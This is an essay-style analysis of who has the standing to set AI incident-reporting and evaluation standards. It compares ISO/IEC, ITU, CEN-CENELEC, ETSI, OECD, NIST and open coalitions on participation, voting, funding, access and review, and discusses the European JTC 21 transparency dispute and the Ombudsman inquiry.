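That makes it worth testing the incident standard before publication. A few authorities and developers could each fill in the ISO/IEC draft for 50 past incidents, including some with several victims, some near misses and some that involved groups of agents. If two people who read the same case file chose different severity levels, the committee could rewrite the field with only one more draft. After publication, the same change could require new software at every company that files reports.

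## Judging whether a body has the standing to decide

Once companies build a schema into their software, it may stay in use for decades, and its harm types and severity levels limit what official statistics can show. Companies, regulators and injured people would often choose different types and levels, so a body that sets them for everyone needs a better claim to decide than having published first.

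### How a list of fields decides what counts

Suppose two suppliers sell rota software to warehouses. In one year, Shiftwright's schedules put 12 employees in hospital and leave another 400 with exhaustion treated at home by their doctors. Its rival's schedules put 30 in hospital and leave another 20 with exhaustion treated at home. If the lowest severity level for harm is a hospital stay, the official figures show 12 incidents for Shiftwright and 30 for the rival. If any injury to health counts, they show 412 and 50. Every record is accurate under either rule, but an inspector with time for one visit would go to the rival under the first rule and to Shiftwright under the second.

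Mandatory fields also affect the totals. If a report must include the name of the AI model, few injured employees can complete it, and most records will come from developers. If it must include the submitter's name, some employees will not file one for fear of losing their jobs.

The AI Act's standards raise the same problem on a larger scale. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC have to make both technical choices and broad discretionary ones about how companies should design and use high-risk systems. A schema involves fewer discretionary choices, since details like the date format don't affect anyone's rights, but deciding on harm types, severity levels and mandatory fields still requires them.

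### Six checks

Readers can judge a body's standing by checking who may take part, who votes, who pays, whether the drafts and final texts are free to read, whether anyone can appeal, and whether a public authority reviews the result. A right to comment is weak if voting members can ignore the comments. Funding matters because an expert whose employer pays for three years of meetings can outlast a volunteer.

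| Body | Who may take part | Who votes | Who pays | Free to read? | Who can appeal | Public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | experts whom national bodies send | national bodies, one vote each | national bodies, buyers of standards, experts' employers | drafts through some national bodies; most final texts are for sale | national bodies | none, unless a government adopts the text |
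| ITU | governments, plus companies and universities that join | members; only governments on texts with regulatory implications | governments and other members | final texts yes, most drafts no | no separate appeal, but governments can object before approval | governments take part directly |
| CEN-CENELEC | experts from national bodies; some European interest groups | national bodies, larger countries having more weight | as for ISO/IEC, plus EU grants | drafts through some national bodies; final texts are for sale, with an exception for cited standards | members; EU governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard | the Commission, for standards it requested |
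| ETSI | companies, authorities and universities that join | members | members, plus some EU funding | final texts yes, most drafts no | members | the Commission, for standards it requested |
| OECD | officials and invited experts | member governments, usually by consensus | member governments | final texts yes, drafts sometimes | nobody outside the governments | governments approve the main texts |
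| NIST | anyone can comment | nobody; the agency decides | US taxpayers | yes | no special procedure | NIST is itself a public authority |
| Open coalitions | anyone can comment or contribute | maintainers or paying members | host organisations, grants, members | usually yes | nobody, but users can copy the format and change it | none |

None of these bodies does well on every check. CEN-CENELEC has the most thorough public review but sells its texts, while NIST publishes everything and leaves the decision to its own staff.

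Price matters more for a schema than for most standards, because every supplier, hospital and volunteer database has to use the same definitions. An ISO/IEC standard often costs more than 100 Swiss francs. A large developer can easily afford that, but the volunteers who run an incident database might work from someone else's summary instead and get the permitted values wrong. ISO and IEC already give away some standards, including their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and could do the same with the incident standard.

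### The WTO's test for an international standard

In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted six principles for bodies that write international standards. The principles matter because WTO members must base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body | Example for an incident schema |
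|---|---|---|
| Transparency | announce its work and publish drafts in time for comments | a database in Kenya can see the proposed fields before the vote |
| Openness | let the relevant bodies of all WTO members join, on equal terms | Kenya's national body can help to write the fields |
| Impartiality and consensus | favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile opposing views | the harm types don't assume EU law |
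| Effectiveness and relevance | respond to regulatory needs, markets and new science | regulators can use the answers |
| Coherence | avoid duplicating or contradicting other international standards | ISO/IEC and the ITU don't publish rival lists |
| Development dimension | help poorer countries take part | somebody pays for training or travel |

ISO, IEC, the ITU and IEEE all claim to follow the WTO's principles. Guidelines from 2003 on cooperation between CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and the European Commission repeat those on openness and transparency. But the WTO doesn't certify standards bodies, so nobody tests these claims unless countries have a trade dispute.

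In a 2012 ruling on American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that a definition from a dolphin conservation agreement wasn't an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. The OECD also admits new members by invitation, so its incident list would probably fail the same test. The ISO/IEC version has a much better chance, since any country's national standards body can apply to join the committee. This is a good reason for the OECD to have handed its list to ISO/IEC, even though the text will take more than two years to become a standard.

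The legal advantage has limits. The WTO rules on technical regulations cover goods, so they apply more clearly to the AI inside a hospital scanner than to a chatbot on a website. The principles also concern procedure, so a body could follow all six and still produce a severity scale that nobody can apply consistently.

### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, tried to count the members of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's standards. Press accounts of its January 2025 report say that 55% of the 143 members it identified came from companies or consultancies. An unsigned web article, *big tech s influence on eu ai standards raises concerns*, reports 23 academics (16%) and 13 members from civil society (9%).

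The same article reports that CEN and CENELEC hadn't disclosed the participants and that the observatory's requests for a list went unanswered. The observatory could therefore count only the people it identified, and it had to decide for itself whose interests they represented.

The European Commission has no official statistics, but it cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or how they described themselves.

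The two counts are closer than they look. The observatory's 55% is about 79 of 143 people. If only eight of those 79 were consultants who called themselves "independent" in the questionnaire, the company group would shrink to 71 and lose its majority. A self-employed consultant could honestly choose either label, even if most of her income came from one AI developer, so the observatory also wants consultants to name their clients.

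Head counts are a poor measure of influence, because national bodies cast the votes and much depends on who has time to write and defend the text. Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, leads the working group on quality management, the subject of EN 18286. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. Other active groups include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

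The EU partly funds four of these organisations. ANEC receives an average operating grant of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million for specific activities. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. A union's AI expert may have colleagues who are busy with machinery and protective clothing, while a large developer can assign several people to AI alone. An official evaluation of the EU's standardisation law found that the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

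The Commission defends the companies' role by arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. Both points also apply to a schema. A developer knows which model versions it can identify from its logs, and it will have to fill in the form. But a developer also benefits if the form doesn't count exhaustion as harm, so its experts shouldn't be the only ones present when the committee sets the lowest severity level.

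### The 2024 ruling on free access

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that the standards formed part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed the reasons for secrecy.

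The ruling requires the Commission to disclose, on request, standards that are part of EU law, but doesn't stop national bodies from selling copies. The Commission considers a standard part of EU law only once the Official Journal has published a reference to it. Until then, the standard creates no presumption of conformity, so the ruling doesn't cover it.

The Commission hadn't cited any standard for the AI Act when it set out this view in February 2026. It cited EN 18286 in October and, by its own reasoning, has had to disclose it on request since then. A small supplier should therefore be able to read the standard before deciding whether to follow it. But this access comes too late for anyone who wanted to change the text, because the committee had already finished its work.

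Whether the ruling covers an incident schema could depend on how the schema is used. The ruling doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 25870 if it remains a voluntary international standard. If a later edition of EN 18286 requires providers to use the fields in ISO/IEC 25870, they will need both texts to comply, and it is less clear whether the Commission would have to disclose ISO/IEC 25870. ISO and IEC would have reason to object, and in December 2024 they took the Commission to the EU's General Court over its disclosure of harmonised standards based on their texts.

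### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, according to the Ombudsman's case page. It complained about the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. Similar rules already apply to the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

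The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she cited the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, under which the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

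The Commission partly conceded this point in its reply of 12 February 2026. It confirmed that it has to monitor the process and check the final drafts, but still left the technical content to the standards bodies. It said seven officials were already registered as observers of JTC 21, where they can explain the law but can't vote or take part in drafting. It also said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and the way the standards fitted together.

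Their checklist asks whether requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people can reproduce the tests. These would be good questions to ask about an incident schema too. A reviewer who asked them would object to a severity field that let two careful people assign different levels to the same incident.

The Commission was much less willing to disclose information. Its officials can see a list of members on the internal platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations involved. Under its code of conduct, experts must not reveal other participants' identities or employers when using information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argued that minutes and drafts aren't part of EU law, and that releasing material used to prepare the standards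 would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

That argument is a reasonable one for withholding a draft, since someone with a nearly finished text might not buy the standard. It is a weak one for withholding a list of affiliations, because people don't buy standards for that information. The Commission had earlier mentioned the protection of personal data, which is a better reason to withhold people's names. But the committee could publish the number of experts from each organisation without naming anyone.

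The Commission also rejected the rules for its expert groups, because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. This is a good objection to banning people with an interest, but not to making them disclose it. The American committee that feeds into SC 42 already publishes the names of its member organisations, and IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia still take part.

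CEN and CENELEC say their efforts to keep the public informed go beyond what is customary. JTC 21 has a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Anyone can also comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. The newsletter is useful, but it doesn't identify which companies argued for a particular clause.

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter dated 30 April, European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the explanations about monitoring and the efforts to include more groups. She considered transparency unresolved because the Court's 2024 ruling concerned finished standards and left open whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness. The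 Commission had already obtained documents and further information from the standards organisations for her to inspect, so it can evidently get some of the material when it asks.

The observatory had slightly weakened its own case. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations and some minutes, and in August the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. EU rules allowed the observatory to request a formal review of that answer, which could have produced a decision to challenge in court, but it didn't request one.

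On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman favoured more openness, as the title of its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. The Ombudsman can't order the Commission to comply, so any effect depends on the Commission. It could act through its proposed regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards, a proposal Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The European Parliament and the member states could add a duty to publish affiliations while they negotiate the text.

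The evidence on Europe shows that outsiders can't check whether large technology companies control JTC 21, though it doesn't prove that they do. This lack of transparency is a serious defect in itself for a committee whose texts can become part of EU law, and it is much easier to fix than the balance of membership. The skipped formal vote makes disclosure more important, because outsiders have one fewer stage at which to notice a problem.

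### ISO/IEC and the ITU

Countries hold the votes in ISO/IEC, and Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. This limits what a company can do through one national committee. But a multinational with offices in ten countries can try to place employees on all ten national committees, while a trade union would have to persuade sister unions abroad to seek seats on theirs.

Many countries take no part in SC 42. In December 2020 its participants and observers together made up less than a third of ISO's roughly 165 members. More have joined since, but participating takes more work than joining. A national body has to find experts, give them time to read hundreds of pages in English, and vote on every draft. ISO can downgrade participating members that persistently fail to vote.

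The schema could suffer as a result. Suppose a health chatbot gives sound advice in English and dangerous advice in Hausa. The OECD's 29 fields include the country and the affected parties but not the language the system was using, so a Nigerian analyst would have to search the descriptions to find similar cases. A delegate from a country with several widely spoken languages would be more likely to notice the gap. Some poorer countries have specialists working on the problem, as the schema from India's communications ministry shows. Inviting them to test the draft would cost much less than paying for three years of meetings.

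Rivalry between the United States and China is a separate problem. Neither country runs SC 42 alone, since the American standards institute provides the secretariat and the committee's first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. The rivalry has been more visible at the ITU, where Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, proposed facial recognition standards in 2019. Critics worried that countries without their own rules would adopt ITU texts as policy, which would let suppliers of surveillance equipment help write those countries' rules.

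For an incident schema, the difficulty would arise in the fields on rights. Governments that agree on a date format may still disagree about whether a wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error is a human rights violation. A committee that needs broad support might choose vaguer wording or drop "human rights violation" as a value, which would make victims of such errors harder to find in the records. There is no public sign that this has happened to ISO/IEC 25870, but the possibility shows why wider representation doesn't always help the people whom AI systems harm. The governments represented may include the ones that harmed them.

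### The OECD and NIST

The OECD avoided much of this conflict by starting with a smaller group. Its members are mostly rich democracies, which can agree on a field for human rights more easily than the whole world could. China and India aren't members. The Global Partnership on AI, which approved the incident list, is somewhat broader and includes India, Brazil and Senegal. But an Indian official who approved the finished list had less influence than the OECD staff who chose its fields.

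NIST has a clear mandate from an elected government, but only that of the United States. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The administration is entitled to set an American agency's priorities, but a foreign database that had copied its harm types from NIST would have to either adopt the change or diverge from NIST.

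### Coalitions that nobody elected

EvalEval's work is more visible than any formal committee's. Anyone can read the schema, the code and the reviewers' comments for free. But its maintainers have the final say, and the people affected by the results did not choose them.

Users can leave, which partly makes up for this. If Drupal's volunteers disliked a change to Every Eval Ever, they could copy the schema and keep using the old version. That option protects them well while the format is voluntary. It would protect them much less if the AI Office accepted evaluation results only in that format, or if Hugging Face required it for every score. A laboratory could still make its own copy, but the organizations that required the original format would not accept its records.

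Most choices in the evaluation schema need technical knowledge more than public consent, but the field that records the evaluator's relationship to the developer is an exception. If a company pays a laboratory to test its model and can veto publication, a buyer needs to know that the laboratory wasn't fully independent. Developers, laboratories and buyers have different interests in which evaluators count as independent, so the maintainers shouldn't settle that among themselves just because they maintain the code.

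MLCommons has formal membership and clearer procedures, but its members include companies whose hardware its MLPerf tests compare. Competitors have good reason to check one another's proposals, but less reason to add a measurement that would make them all look bad.

### Expertise and results, or representation

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. People may accept a decision because it solves their problem, or because they or their representatives took part in making it. Most disputes over standards bodies are about how much weight each source deserves.

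Supporters of expertise can point to CVE, which a small group at MITRE created without an international vote and security teams used because it worked. Engineers would also catch mistakes that a well-balanced committee could easily miss. The missing commas in ETSI's file would be just as harmful if unions and consumer groups had approved it. A slow search for consensus also does harm, because nobody can compare incidents while the committee is still discussing how to record them.

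Supporters of representation reply that expertise can't determine what the schema is for. An engineer can show that two severity levels overlap, and a doctor can estimate how long exhaustion lasts, but neither has special authority to decide whether 400 exhausted employees matter more than 30 in hospital. Injured people also have relevant knowledge. A warehouse employee knows that she won't give her name on a form her manager might see, and the supplier's engineers may never have considered this.

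Representation can still leave people out. A union may speak for permanent employees and overlook agency workers, and a national body may reflect the views of whichever companies joined its committee. The argument for representation is therefore strongest when it is limited to including particular people in particular decisions, rather than every group in every meeting.

| Decision in the schema | What it mainly needs | Reason |
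|---|---|---|
| File format, date format, structure of identifiers | expertise | a wrong choice breaks software, and hardly anybody's interests differ |
| Unit and direction of a score | expertise | evaluators can show that an entry is wrong |
| Names of models and versions | expertise, with an outside check | developers know the versions but might hide a bad record behind a new name |
| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | both | testers know the arrangements, while buyers bear the cost of a misleading label |
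| Harm types | representation, with expert editing | a harm without its own category is hard to find or count |
| Severity levels | both | experts can make the levels distinct, but the thresholds depend on values |
| Mandatory fields | representation of everyone who files reports | a field that some people can't or won't complete excludes them |
| Fields hidden from the public | representation, with legal advice | victims, companies and researchers want different things |
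| Events that must be reported | a legislator | only public authority can impose the duty |

For the decisions that need both, any trial of a draft on past incidents should include authorities, developers, and unions and patient groups from several continents. Experts can fix unclear wording. If the groups understand the wording but still disagree about whether exhaustion counts as an "incident" or a "hazard", their disagreement is about values. The committee should then put the options to its voting members, publish the reasons for the choice, and let the losing side appeal.
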